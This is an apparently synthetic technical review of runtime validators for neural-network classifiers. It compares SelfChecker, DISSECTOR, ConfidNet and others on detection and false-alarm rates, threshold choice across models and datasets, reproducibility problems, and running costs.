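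The Siamese network was trained with blur as the only alteration, but it also detected others. Averaged over three datasets and three subject models, its AUC for separating altered images from normal ones was 95% for blur, 94% for contrast, 91% for brightness and 88% for zoom. With the cut-offs applied, it recognised 77.2% of all altered images. Foreign images were harder to separate from normal and altered ones, with an average AUC of 80.5%. One reason is that some alterations make familiar images look foreign, as when enough contrast makes a pair of trousers resemble a handwritten 1.

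### A high AUC with many false alarms

InputReflector's average AUC on altered images was 91.84%, but with the threshold set to catch 95% of them, it raised false alarms on 42.80% of normal images.

Both figures can be true because AUC is measured over pairs of one normal and one altered image, as the share in which the altered image ranks as more suspicious. At that threshold, the pairs certain to be ranked wrongly are those that combine a flagged normal image with one of the 5% of altered images that were missed. They make up 0.428 × 0.05, or 2.1%, of all pairs, so even an AUC of 97.9% would be compatible with the same number of false alarms. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, about 63% of normal images would pass at an AUC of 91.84%, which is not far from the measured 57.2%.

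The averages also hide large differences between datasets and subject models. In each cell below, the first number is the AUC and the second is the share of normal images that passed when InputReflector caught 95% of the altered ones.

| | ConvNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.9% / 100% | 99.4% / 64% | 98.0% / 88% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 98.6% / 87% | 92.4% / 35% | 94.6% / 71% |
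| CIFAR-10 | 78.8% / 20% | 80.8% / 20% | 84.1% / 29% |

A system that had to catch 95% of altered images would reject most normal images on CIFAR-10 but almost none on digits with ConvNet.

The table's entry for VGG-16 on MNIST is inconsistent. It reports that 36% of normal digits raised false alarms and 5% of altered digits went undetected. At least 1.8% of the pairs of one normal and one altered digit must therefore be ranked in the wrong order, which limits the AUC to 98.2%, but the reported AUC is 99.4%. The error rates and the AUC may come from different runs, or one of them may be wrong, so the individual entries are less reliable than the overall pattern.

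Retraining the subject models with blurred images is a simpler alternative to InputReflector for handling altered images. On a mixture of normal and altered images, the subject models' average accuracy was 50.1%. InputReflector raised it to 84.6%, and retraining raised it to 84.0%. However, retraining can't reject foreign images, and it is more sensitive to what else is in the training data. When the researchers added adversarial images as well, ResNet-20's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs fell from 81.6% to 75.4% after retraining, while InputReflector's was 83.0%.

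### ConfidNet: predicting the probability of the true class

Corbière and colleagues introduced ConfidNet in 2019 to predict a classifier's failures. Its aim is to catch misclassified inputs, whether or not they look unfamiliar. The method freezes the subject model's feature-extraction layers and trains a small additional network on their output. For a training image $x$ with true label $y$, the small network's target is the probability that the subject model gives to that label:

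$$c^*(x)=p_y(x)$$

The target equals the top softmax probability when the subject model is right and is lower when the model is wrong. Suppose the model assigns probability 0.98 to the digit 1 and 0.015 to the digit 7, and the image shows a 7. Its softmax confidence is 0.98, but the target is 0.015. The target for a wrong answer can't exceed one half, because another class has at least as much probability. With ten classes, a target below 0.1 means the model is wrong, because the top probability is at least 0.1.

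The true label is available only in training, so in deployment ConfidNet has to estimate the target from the same high-level image features that the subject model uses for its prediction. Unlike SelfChecker and DISSECTOR, it can't use earlier layers to distinguish inputs for which those features are similar.

Xiao and colleagues object that ConfidNet overfits because it learns from the subject model's own training set, where errors are scarce. Guérin and colleagues' 34-layer network, for example, made very few errors on its training set. When errors are this rare, a validator that always outputs a value near 1 already has a very small average loss. It can reduce the loss further by memorising the few errors, without learning to recognise errors on new images.

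In Xiao and colleagues' own tests, with a threshold chosen on held-out data, ConfidNet caught an average of 54.3% of errors with a false-alarm rate of 4.0%. That performance makes it a useful validator despite the objection. They attribute its limits to overfitting but don't test this explanation, for example by varying the number of errors in the training data. Their scores also aren't comparable with those of Corbière and colleagues, who treat correct predictions as the positive class.

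Training ConfidNet on held-out images would give it more realistic examples of errors, but the number of examples would depend on the subject model's accuracy. The 16-layer network on CIFAR-100 gets about a third of new images wrong, so 10,000 held-out images would yield roughly 3,300 errors. The 8-layer network on MNIST is right 99.36% of the time, so 10,000 images would yield about 64.

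## The work of building and maintaining a validator

Besides training a validator, its builders have to choose layers of the subject model, decide what to attach to them and how to combine the results, and collect labelled examples. They have to repeat much of this work whenever the subject model changes.

### The decisions

The table compares the decisions for two validators that read a network's internal layers.

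| Decision | DISSECTOR | SelfChecker |
|---|---|---|
| Which layers to use | A person picks them | A search picks them from a list fixed in advance |
| What to attach | A new output layer | Nothing, because training activations serve as the reference |
| How to train it | Train each output layer on the training data | No training, but every training image passes through the model once |
| How to weight the layers | Pick one of three types of growth | One vote per selected layer |
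| Which deviating examples to collect | Misclassified held-out images, for the threshold | Misclassified held-out images, for the search |
| What to redo after retraining | Output layers, weights and threshold | Densities and layer search |

Choosing what to attach is difficult. In ResNet-101, a 101-layer classifier for ImageNet, the first group of layers turns an image into 256 maps of 56 × 56 numbers, or 802,816 activations. Connecting all of them to 1,000 classes would take about 803 million weights, roughly 18 times as many as in all of ResNet-101. Averaging each map to a single number reduces this to 256,000 weights but discards each feature's position in the image, so the sub-model may guess badly even on normal images. Extra hidden layers would improve its guesses, but its answer would then depend more on the new layers and less on what the subject model has computed.

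### DISSECTOR's code

A reposted copy of DISSECTOR's code includes six ready-made sub-models for ResNet-101. The user has to write a file of layer names and sizes. Training sub-models is planned but not yet supported, so anyone with a different network has to write the training code too.

On ImageNet, the code's three weightings give AUCs of 82.50%, 82.23% and 85.62%. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, the best weighting would catch about 44% of beyond-inputs and the worst about 37%, both at a 5% false-alarm rate. That difference is large enough to justify testing all three on held-out data.

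Xiao and colleagues write in their second paper that Wang and colleagues did not publish how to build and train sub-models for different networks. Xiao and colleagues wrote this part themselves from the description and obtained AUCs close to the original ones in the same settings. They caution that results may depend on the sub-models' design.

An unofficial version of Wang and colleagues' system appeared on GitHub in August 2022, and its last listed change was in October of that year. The repository is 28.3 kilobytes, far too small to hold trained sub-models for ImageNet, since a single output layer on ResNet-101's last 2,048 activations has about two million weights.

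### Searching for layers automatically

Software can make some of these decisions. In 2019, Lu and colleagues built SaneDL's assertions automatically from the data flowing through a model. SelfChecker chooses layers automatically by searching every combination, about a million per predicted class for a 20-layer network.

The search is feasible because it never runs the network again. Xiao and colleagues first work out and store the class each layer infers for each held-out image. Testing a combination then only requires counting how many of its layers agree with the subject model. Across all combinations of 20 layers, there are 20 × 2¹⁹, or about 10.5 million, votes to count per image. For 10,000 held-out images the total is about 105 billion, which an ordinary computer can handle. The number of classes doesn't change this total, because each image has only one predicted class.

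Xiao and colleagues describe no shortcut for deeper networks. A network with a hundred layers would have about 10³⁰ combinations of layers, which would take tens of trillions of years to test at a billion per second. A greedy search, which starts with the best single layer and keeps adding whichever layer helps most, would test at most 5,050 combinations but could miss the best one. A person can also shorten the list of layers before the search. The six layers behind DISSECTOR's ready-made sub-models have only 63 combinations.

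SelfChecker also depends on such a shortlist. Xiao and colleagues count eight layers in ConvNet, the smallest of their classifiers. Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues count 25 in the CIFAR-10 version of the same network in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (2024), and note that SelfChecker uses only the activation layers. Eight layers have 255 possible combinations, and 25 have more than 33 million. Pinconschi and colleagues also found that the code for the validators they examined fixed many settings in advance, including the layers to consider for a given model, so somebody has to adapt the code to each new network even though the search over combinations is automatic.

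Automation does not remove the need for labelled data either. Xiao and colleagues found that SelfChecker's substitute answers improved accuracy only with more than 200 held-out images per class. For CIFAR-100, that would require over 20,000 labelled images, twice as many as they had.

### Running times

Wang and colleagues report that DISSECTOR adds only 3.3 to 5.8 milliseconds per input, but Xiao and colleagues measured an average of 50.47 milliseconds. Xiao and colleagues say the lower figure covers only the last step, which turns the sub-models' class probabilities into a validity score, while theirs also includes producing those probabilities. A deployed validator has to do both, so the longer measurement is more relevant.

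The table gives the times Xiao and colleagues measured, in milliseconds per image, on a ten-core computer with a consumer graphics card. The SelfChecker++ figures come from their second paper and are for images that raise an alarm and need a generated replacement.

| | ConvNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConfidNet | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.36 |
| SelfOracle | 0.96 | 1.35 | 1.79 |
| SelfChecker | 26.47 | 35.83 | 42.63 |
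| DISSECTOR | 29.74 | 58.34 | 63.33 |
| SelfChecker++ | 67.90 | 180.17 | 258.75 |

ConfidNet's time includes the subject model's own computation, so that computation takes about a millisecond at most and can't account for DISSECTOR's 50 milliseconds. Linear output layers are also quick to evaluate. Xiao and colleagues don't break that time down by step, but part of it may come from how they implemented the sub-models. A version that computes all the layers' probabilities in one pass might be much faster.

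SelfChecker's slowness is harder to avoid because its density estimates use every training image at every layer. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, with 40,000 training images and 20 layers, checking one new image means evaluating 800,000 bell curves. Xiao and colleagues plan to run the classes in parallel, which would shorten the wait but not reduce the computation.

For the steering networks, SelfChecker takes 63 to 68 milliseconds and SelfOracle 43 to 46, because both examine 32 frames before raising an alarm. SelfOracle's simulator produced a new frame every 83 to 100 milliseconds, so either validator could keep up if nothing else were using the processor. A real car may have a faster camera, and Xiao and colleagues say both validators must be faster for real-time use.

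### Reproducing three validators

Pinconschi and colleagues tried to rerun SelfChecker and DeepInfer, two published validators that predict whether the subject model's answer is wrong, and adapted a third tool, Prophecy, to the same task.

*Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment* presents DeepInfer. This system starts from a condition that a correct output should meet and works backwards through the network's formulas to conditions on each input feature, such as a customer's age. It then counts how many of these conditions a new input violates. Prophecy trains a decision tree at each layer to predict from the neurons' values whether the network's answer is right, and combines the layers' predictions by vote. Two of the study's authors had helped develop Prophecy.

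SelfChecker's published package contained only ConvNet with CIFAR-10, one of the ten combinations of network and dataset in Xiao and colleagues' first paper. The results for that combination agreed well with the originals. The detection rate was 64.0% (originally 61.9%), the false-alarm rate was 3.0% (originally 2.0%), and F1 was 72.6% (originally 72.7%).

DeepInfer's package contained 29 small networks for tabular data on bank customers, credit, house prices and diabetes. The code ran, but the results matched the paper for only the eight networks for house prices and diabetes. Pinconschi and colleagues looked into the mismatches and found that different networks had their own copies of the same script, and that the copies for the bank networks left out one branch of the code. The credit scripts read some values from a file instead of computing them.

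They could not reliably reproduce DeepInfer's second table of results, even after consulting its developers. Among other problems, the names of two of the bank networks were swapped between the folders for the two tables.

The package also contained only test data. To run the other validators on DeepInfer's networks, the researchers had to download the original datasets and prepare training and held-out sets themselves.

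DeepInfer stopped with an error on images because it could not handle their dimensions. Pinconschi and colleagues got it running by applying its conditions at an inner layer and skipping the layers it did not support. SelfChecker failed on tabular data because its density estimates require inverting a matrix, which is impossible when some activations are exact combinations of others. They fixed this by adding a small constant to the matrix, but their paper gives the constant as 0.1 in one sentence and 0.01 two sentences later. Such discrepancies make this work hard to repeat. Prophecy ran on both kinds of data without changes, although its results varied between runs until they fixed its random seed.

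SelfChecker's code could only report totals for a whole test set, and an attempt to make it output a separate verdict for each input failed. A developer would have to rewrite part of the code before using it to block individual wrong answers.

The validators also differed in how much computing they needed. The table gives the figures for CIFAR-10 on a 48-core server:

| | Preparation | Checking the test set | Peak memory |
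|---|---|---|---|
| SelfChecker | 32 minutes | 23 minutes | 40 GB |
| Prophecy | 2 minutes | 26 seconds | 4 GB |
| DeepInfer | 56 seconds | 29 seconds | 28 GB |

SelfChecker's checking time averages 135 milliseconds per image over the 10,000 test images, five times what Xiao and colleagues measured for the same network with a graphics card. On the small tabular networks, all three validators finished each phase in under ten seconds.

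### Checking the study's own counts

To compare the validators, Pinconschi and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which combines all four counts of alarms. Let $a$ be the number of correct alarms, $b$ the false alarms, $c$ the missed errors and $d$ the correct answers that raise no alarm. Then

$$\text{MCC}=\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

A value of 1 means perfect detection, and 0 means that alarms are unrelated to errors. DeepInfer performed best on average by this measure.

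However, the counts behind this ranking are inconsistent. ConvNet misclassifies 1,955 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, so a validator's correct alarms and missed errors should total 1,955. They do for SelfChecker, but for DeepInfer they total 4,401. The columns for correct and false alarms are probably swapped for both DeepInfer and Prophecy, because exchanging them makes the total match the number of errors for all 30 networks in the study.

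| CIFAR-10 | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfChecker | 64% | 3% | 0.69 |
| DeepInfer, as published | 89% | 27% | 0.63 |
| DeepInfer, columns exchanged | 76% | 49% | 0.22 |
| Prophecy, as published | 5% | 2% | 0.06 |
| Prophecy, columns exchanged | 10% | 1% | 0.20 |
| Prophecy with balanced examples, as published | 74% | 18% | 0.50 |
| Prophecy with balanced examples, columns exchanged | 73% | 19% | 0.47 |

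After the exchange, DeepInfer flags almost half of ConvNet's correct answers. Its average MCC on the tabular networks falls from 0.41 to about −0.05, no better than guessing, while Prophecy's falls from 0.31 to about 0.21. SelfChecker's published average of 0.33 is not a reliable measure of how well it detects errors on tabular data, because its counts use 538 errors for each of the twelve bank-customer networks, which make between 189 and 538 each.

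Prophecy's two results on CIFAR-10 also show why it is important to collect enough deviating examples. ConvNet made few errors on its training images, so the decision trees had little to learn from. Balancing the right and wrong answers in Prophecy's training data greatly increased the share of errors it caught, whichever way round the columns are, but also caused many more false alarms.

### When the subject model changes

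Retraining a network can change what its neurons respond to even if its accuracy stays the same. Suppose a sub-model computes its logit for the digit 7 by multiplying neuron A's activation by 3 and subtracting neuron B's activation. An image of a 7 that activates A at 1 and B at 0 gets a logit of 3. If the two neurons swap roles during retraining, the same image activates A at 0 and B at 1, and the logit drops to −1. Retraining also adjusts the subject model's later layers to the swap, but the sub-model's output layer still has the old weights.

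Everything based on internal activations therefore needs rebuilding, including SelfChecker's densities and layer choices. SelfOracle avoids most of this work because it reads only camera images. Maryam and colleagues' DEEPNAQQAL also avoids most of it because it has its own copy of VGG16, but it still needs people to label its examples.

Rebuilding also requires knowing which data the subject model was trained on. If some of its training images end up in the held-out set, the model may make too few errors on that set to guide the choice of layers or threshold. Pinconschi and colleagues could not rule out such an overlap in their experiments and expect the same difficulty with any ready-made network.

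Retraining less often would reduce this work. *A Framework for On the Fly Input Refinement for Deep Learning Models* (Rathnasuriya, 2025) proposes adjusting troublesome inputs while the system runs instead of retraining the model. The method is meant for small variations that cause errors, such as a minor syntax change in code, a rephrased sentence or a shift in lighting. If the subject model stays the same, a validator built on its layers can stay in use. But refined inputs may produce different scores from the originals, so developers would still need to check the validator's threshold.

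## Why the right threshold depends on the model and the dataset

The effect of a threshold depends on where the scores of normal and deviating inputs fall. Those scores depend on the subject model and the data, so a threshold that suits one network and dataset may fail on another. The best threshold also depends on how common deviating inputs are and how harmful false alarms and missed deviating inputs would be.

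### The argument against reusing a threshold

The argument has three premises:

1. A threshold cuts a distribution of scores into alarms and non-alarms.
2. The subject model and the data produce that distribution.
3. The distribution differs from one combination of model and data to another.

It follows that a fixed number will generally give different detection and false-alarm rates on different combinations.

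The first premise is true by definition. For a validity score $V$ and a threshold $t$,

$$\text{false-alarm rate}=P(V<t\mid\text{normal}),\qquad \text{detection rate}=P(V<t\mid\text{deviating})$$

If either distribution changes, the corresponding rate usually changes too, even though $t$ stays the same.

The right threshold depends on the model in different ways for different validators. DISSECTOR computes its score from the subject model's activations, so changing the model can change the scores themselves. SelfOracle gives a camera frame the same score whichever network is driving. But a frame counts as deviating only if the car is about to crash, so the driving network still affects which scores belong to deviating frames.

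*Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses the robustness radius as a validity score. The radius is the largest amount by which any or all pixels can each change without changing the network's label. On a seven-layer digit classifier, a threshold of 0.01 rejected 75% of misclassified images and only 3% of correctly classified ones, in samples of 100 each. The radii on that network never exceeded 0.04 and were much smaller than those on a simpler digit classifier with about 100 neurons.

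Part of that difference may come from how Liu and colleagues measured the radius. Exact radii take too long to compute for larger networks, so they used a faster method that gives a lower estimate. On the simpler classifier, the non-zero estimates ranged from 44% to 100% of the exact values. A threshold fitted to exact radii could therefore be wrong for estimated ones, even on the same network.

On a CIFAR-10 classifier with 73.66% accuracy, correctly classified images had almost the same radii as images altered by FGSM, a simple adversarial attack, so no threshold could have separated the two groups well.

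A reused threshold may still work if two combinations of model and dataset happen to have similar scores, or if normal and deviating inputs are so far apart that many thresholds separate them. The argument also applies only to fixed numbers, so a rule for choosing them, such as "flag the lowest-scoring 5% of normal held-out inputs", can be reused, although it gives a new number each time.

### One threshold on two models

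Suppose that the validity scores on two models follow bell curves with these means and standard deviations:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Normal inputs | 0.90 ± 0.05 | 0.75 ± 0.10 |
| Deviating inputs | 0.70 ± 0.10 | 0.50 ± 0.15 |

Five percent of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below its mean. For model A, a false-alarm rate of 5% therefore requires a threshold of 0.90 − 1.645 × 0.05, or about 0.818. This threshold is 1.18 standard deviations above the mean of the deviating inputs, so 88% of them fall below it and are detected. The same calculation for model B gives a threshold of 0.586 and a detection rate of 72%.

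The next table shows what happens when each threshold is used on both models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms at 0.818 | 5% | 75% |
| Detection at 0.818 | 88% | 98% |
| False alarms at 0.586 | Almost none | 5% |
| Detection at 0.586 | 13% | 72% |

Using model A's threshold on model B makes the validator flag three quarters of all normal inputs, which somebody would soon notice. Using model B's threshold on model A is a harder mistake to notice. The validator then misses 87% of the deviating inputs but raises almost no false alarms, so only a test with labelled examples of deviating inputs would reveal the problem.

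Bell curves are a simplification, since about 2% of model A's curve lies above 1, where a validity score capped at 1 can't go. The shape is still plausible, because Liu and colleagues found that the radii of correctly classified inputs followed a bell curve on most of their networks.

### The same ranking on a different scale

Model B's validator is worse than model A's, with an AUC of 92% compared with 96%. But the right threshold can also change when a validator's quality stays the same.

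Let $g$ be any function that stretches or squeezes the scores without changing their order. AUC depends only on that order, so it stays the same. And because

$$V<t\quad\text{exactly when}\quad g(V)<g(t),$$

the threshold $g(t)$ now raises the same alarms that $t$ raised before. Keeping the old number would raise different ones.

Ordinary differences between networks can stretch a score in this way. One of DISSECTOR's layer scores depends only on the gap between two logits. If a sub-model's logits all double, layer scores of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90 become 0.69, 0.90 and 0.99. A threshold of 0.65, which used to flag the lowest score, no longer flags any of them, and the equivalent threshold is now 0.78. With several sub-models, stretching each layer's score can also change how inputs rank by their weighted mean score, so AUC may change too.

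AUC can also favour the wrong validator for the threshold that somebody intends to use. Compare the validator on model A with a second one whose normal inputs score 0.90 ± 0.05 and whose deviating inputs score 0.767 ± 0.05:

| | Validator on model A | Second validator |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 96.3% | 97.0% |
| Detection at 1% false alarms | 80% | 63% |
| Detection at 20% false alarms | 94% | 97% |

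The second validator has the higher AUC but is much worse when false alarms must be rare. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports this pattern in detectors of prompt injection, which is text that tries to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions. The detectors that ranked inputs best overall were not always the best at low false-alarm rates.

### Costs and the share of deviating inputs

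Even for one model and one dataset, no single threshold is always best. Let $\pi$ be the share of inputs that deviate, $c_F$ the loss from a false alarm and $c_M$ the loss from missing a deviating input. Correct decisions incur no loss. Let $f_N(s)$ and $f_D(s)$ be the probability densities of the scores of normal and deviating inputs at a score $s$.

For inputs with score $s$, raising an alarm has an expected cost proportional to $c_F(1-\pi)f_N(s)$, because the alarm is a mistake if the input is normal. Staying silent has an expected cost proportional to $c_M\,\pi f_D(s)$. An alarm is the cheaper choice when the second cost is larger, which gives the likelihood-ratio rule:

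$$\frac{f_D(s)}{f_N(s)}>\frac{c_F\,(1-\pi)}{c_M\,\pi}$$

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely the score is for a deviating input as for a normal one. It depends on the subject model and the data, while the right side depends only on the costs and on how common deviating inputs are. If the ratio falls steadily as the score rises, the rule amounts to a single threshold at the score where the two sides are equal.

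The table gives that threshold for models A and B under four sets of conditions.

| Share of deviating inputs | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best threshold, model A | Best threshold, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.817 | 0.627 |
| 20% | 1 | 0.789 | 0.557 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.736 | 0.430 |
| 1% | 20 | 0.785 | 0.547 |

The best threshold is lower when deviating inputs are rare, because an alarm then needs stronger evidence, and higher when misses are more harmful. If 1% of inputs deviate, model A's threshold of 0.818 is best only if a miss does about a hundred times as much harm as a false alarm.

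Precision also depends on the share of inputs that deviate. On model A with a threshold of 0.818, if 1% of 10,000 inputs deviate, the validator raises 88 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so 15% of the alarms are correct. If 20% deviate, it raises about 1,760 correct alarms and 400 false ones, so 81% are correct.

A small increase in the threshold raises the detection rate in proportion to $f_D(t)$ and the false-alarm rate in proportion to $f_N(t)$. The likelihood ratio is therefore the slope of the ROC curve, and the best threshold is the one where this slope equals the right side of the rule.

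The best setting for SelfChecker's second check depends on the dataset. In the Fashion-MNIST test from the first section, leaving the check out added about nine false alarms for each extra error caught. In Xiao and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results for the same kind of network, leaving it out caught 103 more errors and added 437 false alarms, or about four per extra error. If a missed error is as harmful as six false alarms in both cases, the check is worth using on Fashion-MNIST but not on CIFAR-100.

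People seldom know the costs or the share of deviating inputs precisely, and both can change. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* gives fraud detection as an example and proposes keeping every setting that could be best under some combination of costs and shares, then choosing one when the conditions are known.

The settings worth keeping are those on the convex hull of the ROC points, the outline a string would form if stretched over the top of them. Suppose a validator has three settings, which detect 60%, 70% and 95% of deviating inputs at false-alarm rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. The 70% setting is never the best choice, because picking at random between the other two, in the right proportion, detects 76% at the same 5% false-alarm rate.

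### Tests on new data

Several papers from 2026 tested how real thresholds perform on new data. The most extensive, *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), examines detectors that use a language model's activations to tell whether the model is complying with a request. It fitted a detector and a threshold in each of 20 subject areas and tested them in every other area, 380 combinations in all.

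Inputs were ranked almost as well across areas (AUC 94.3%) as within an area (95.2%), but the thresholds transferred less reliably. Thresholds set for a false-alarm rate of 5% gave a median rate of 7% in other areas, and a rate of at least 26% in the worst one in twenty combinations. Average accuracy fell only from 90.3% to 88.0%, which doesn't show how poor the worst results were. Accuracy in the worst combinations was 55.6%, close to guessing.

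In *SECURE-AI* (2026), a threshold that worked well on one part of a dataset worked poorly on another. The system recognises coughs in sound recordings and rejects a detection if it is too far from a set of reference coughs. The distance accounts for how much the reference coughs vary in each direction. A threshold of 39.5 gave an F1 of 82.0% on the held-out set but 34.3% on the test set. Genuine coughs in the test set had an average distance of 44.7, so the threshold rejected many of them.

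*SECURE-AI*'s own explanation suggests that this happened because it took the reference coughs from the held-out set and then chose the threshold on the same set. Those coughs were close to themselves, so their distances were too small to represent new recordings. Using separate data for the reference and the threshold might have prevented much of the loss. *SECURE-AI* instead treats the result as evidence that thresholds do not transfer between distributions. The score itself still ranked the test recordings fairly well, with an AUC of 86%.

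Sometimes a detector's score separates normal and out-of-distribution inputs too poorly for any threshold to work well. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) tested out-of-distribution detectors that use models trained on images and text. In one comparison, a threshold that accepts 95% of ImageNet images also accepted between 93.7% and 99.3% of the images that counted as out-of-distribution. With so much overlap, rejecting most out-of-distribution images would mean rejecting most normal ones too. The best detector also varied with the dataset and the model.

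However, a threshold can sometimes transfer between models or attacks. *HalluProbe* (2026) looks for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker has planted in a model. It calibrated a threshold on one attack or one model and used it on others, and detection accuracy changed only marginally. The paper suggests this is because its method pushes the scores of clean and backdoored models far apart.

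A simple calculation supports that explanation. Suppose normal and deviating scores follow bell curves of equal width, and neither error rate may exceed about 2.3%. If the means are four standard deviations apart, only one threshold works. If they are six apart, any threshold in a band two standard deviations wide works, so the scores can shift noticeably before either error rate exceeds the limit.

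Thresholds can also carry over to new data that resemble the old. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) describes a system that makes doubtful statements in a long text vaguer. Thresholds fitted on one benchmark of long factual answers kept the error risk broadly near its target on another, although the results were worse than on the original.

### Xiao and colleagues' comparison on ordinary images

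DISSECTOR came without instructions for setting its threshold, and Xiao and colleagues argue that the right value varies between models and datasets. Their main evidence is a comparison of four validators.

They trained three classifiers on each of four image datasets, with 10,000 held-out and 10,000 test images per dataset, and averaged the results over three runs. An image counted as deviating if the classifier got it wrong. For both ConfidNet and DISSECTOR, they chose the threshold with the highest F1 on the held-out images. They set SelfOracle to 0.05, a target false-alarm rate of 5%.

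Each cell in the table gives the detection rate, the false-alarm rate and F1, in percent.

| Dataset and network | Subject model's errors | SelfOracle | DISSECTOR | ConfidNet | SelfChecker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ConvNet | 0.6% | 19 / 4.4 / 5 | 61 / 0.2 / 61 | 61 / 0.6 / 48 | 63 / 0.2 / 63 |
| MNIST, VGG-16 | 1.1% | 20 / 4.3 / 8 | 68 / 0.3 / 69 | 62 / 0.5 / 61 | 74 / 0.3 / 74 |
| MNIST, ResNet-20 | 0.5% | 33 / 4.5 / 7 | 46 / 0.4 / 42 | 50 / 0.5 / 41 | 59 / 0.3 / 54 |
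| Fashion-MNIST, ConvNet | 7.9% | 10 / 5.6 / 11 | 48 / 4.0 / 49 | 38 / 0.7 / 52 | 42 / 0.5 / 56 |
| Fashion-MNIST, VGG-16 | 6.3% | 8 / 5.8 / 8 | 48 / 4.2 / 46 | 43 / 1.0 / 55 | 47 / 0.9 / 59 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-20 | 7.3% | 10 / 5.7 / 11 | 55 / 3.8 / 54 | 48 / 1.1 / 59 | 52 / 1.0 / 63 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | 19.6% | 5 / 4.0 / 8 | 61 / 9.8 / 61 | 59 / 2.3 / 70 | 62 / 2.0 / 73 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 7.8% | 6 / 3.9 / 8 | 54 / 4.5 / 52 | 43 / 3.0 / 48 | 49 / 1.2 / 61 |
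| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 7.9% | 7 / 4.0 / 9 | 48 / 4.9 / 47 | 50 / 1.0 / 62 | 52 / 0.6 / 65 |
| CIFAR-100, ConvNet | 56.0% | 30 / 27.0 / 40 | 73 / 18.6 / 78 | 82 / 63.9 / 71 | 92 / 48.5 / 80 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 33.2% | 10 / 7.9 / 17 | 83 / 23.8 / 72 | 78 / 16.2 / 74 | 84 / 6.6 / 85 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 30.5% | 11 / 7.6 / 17 | 75 / 21.6 / 67 | 61 / 13.6 / 64 | 81 / 7.1 / 82 |

SelfChecker has the highest F1 in every row, with an average of 67.9%. ConfidNet averages 58.8%, DISSECTOR 58.2% and SelfOracle 12.5%.

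DISSECTOR's false-alarm rate ranges from 0.24% to 23.78%, even though the same rule set its threshold every time. The rate mostly rises with the error rate of the classifier being checked. DISSECTOR flags under 0.4% of correct answers when the classifier is wrong about 1% of the time or less, around 4% or 5% when it is wrong 6% to 8% of the time, and 19% to 24% when it is wrong on at least 30% of images.

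Choosing thresholds by F1 would produce such a pattern even if the scores never changed. With model A's bell curves, the threshold with the highest F1 gives a false-alarm rate of 0.09% when 1% of inputs deviate and 2.7% when 30% do, a thirtyfold difference. DISSECTOR's spread is therefore good evidence that the right threshold depends on how common errors are, but weaker evidence that the scores themselves differ between networks. Using one network's threshold on another would have tested this directly, but Xiao and colleagues fitted a new threshold each time, and their tables don't list the thresholds.

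False-alarm rates also vary widely for validators other than DISSECTOR. ConfidNet's rate ranges from 0.46% to 63.90%. On CIFAR-100 with ConvNet, its F1 is 70.9%, slightly below the 71.8% that flagging every image would achieve. SelfChecker's rate ranges from 0.23% to 48.46%, although its vote always uses the same cut-off. This is closer to a test of a fixed threshold, except that Xiao and colleagues also ran a new layer search for each network.

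SelfOracle's false-alarm rates range from 3.94% to 26.98%, which suggests that its 5% setting also fails to carry over, although the highest rate looks like an anomaly. SelfOracle reads only the image, so for a given dataset it should flag the same images whichever classifier it accompanies. The rates in the table imply that it flagged 8.7% of all CIFAR-100 test images with either VGG-16 or ResNet-20, but 28.8% with ConvNet. Xiao and colleagues added the ConvNet test in their second paper and probably used a different autoencoder or threshold for it.

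Without that test, SelfOracle's false-alarm rates lie between 3.94% and 7.88%, fairly close to the target, so its rule for adjusting the threshold to each dataset worked reasonably well. Its detection rates are low because it looks for unfamiliar images but was tested on finding misclassified ones, most of which look ordinary. Xiao and colleagues attribute the poor results to SelfOracle being designed for video frames, which change little from one moment to the next.

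### The comparison on adversarial images

Xiao and colleagues also tested DISSECTOR and SelfChecker++, whose alarms work the same way as SelfChecker's, on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial images. They generated the adversarial images with the FGSM and PGD attacks and the test generators RobOT and ADAPT. The subject models were ConvNet for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10.

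| F1 | RobOT | ADAPT | FGSM | PGD | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISSECTOR, MNIST | 10.8% | 34.2% | 21.9% | 2.3% | 0.3–0.8% |
| DISSECTOR, Fashion-MNIST | 65.3% | 82.7% | 73.5% | 67.0% | 11.0–11.8% |
| DISSECTOR, CIFAR-10 | 60.5% | 48.7% | 51.2% | 28.2% | 5.1–5.9% |
| SelfChecker++, MNIST | 71.4% | 84.4% | 77.8% | 56.7% | 0.7–0.9% |
| SelfChecker++, Fashion-MNIST | 84.0% | 88.6% | 80.9% | 77.1% | 7.3–7.7% |
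| SelfChecker++, CIFAR-10 | 84.9% | 83.0% | 87.2% | 85.1% | 3.6–4.0% |

DISSECTOR's F1 ranges from 2.30% to 82.66%. Xiao and colleagues note that a validator with a high AUC still performs poorly with a bad threshold. They conclude that DISSECTOR is sensitive to the choice of threshold, while SelfChecker++ is robust to it.

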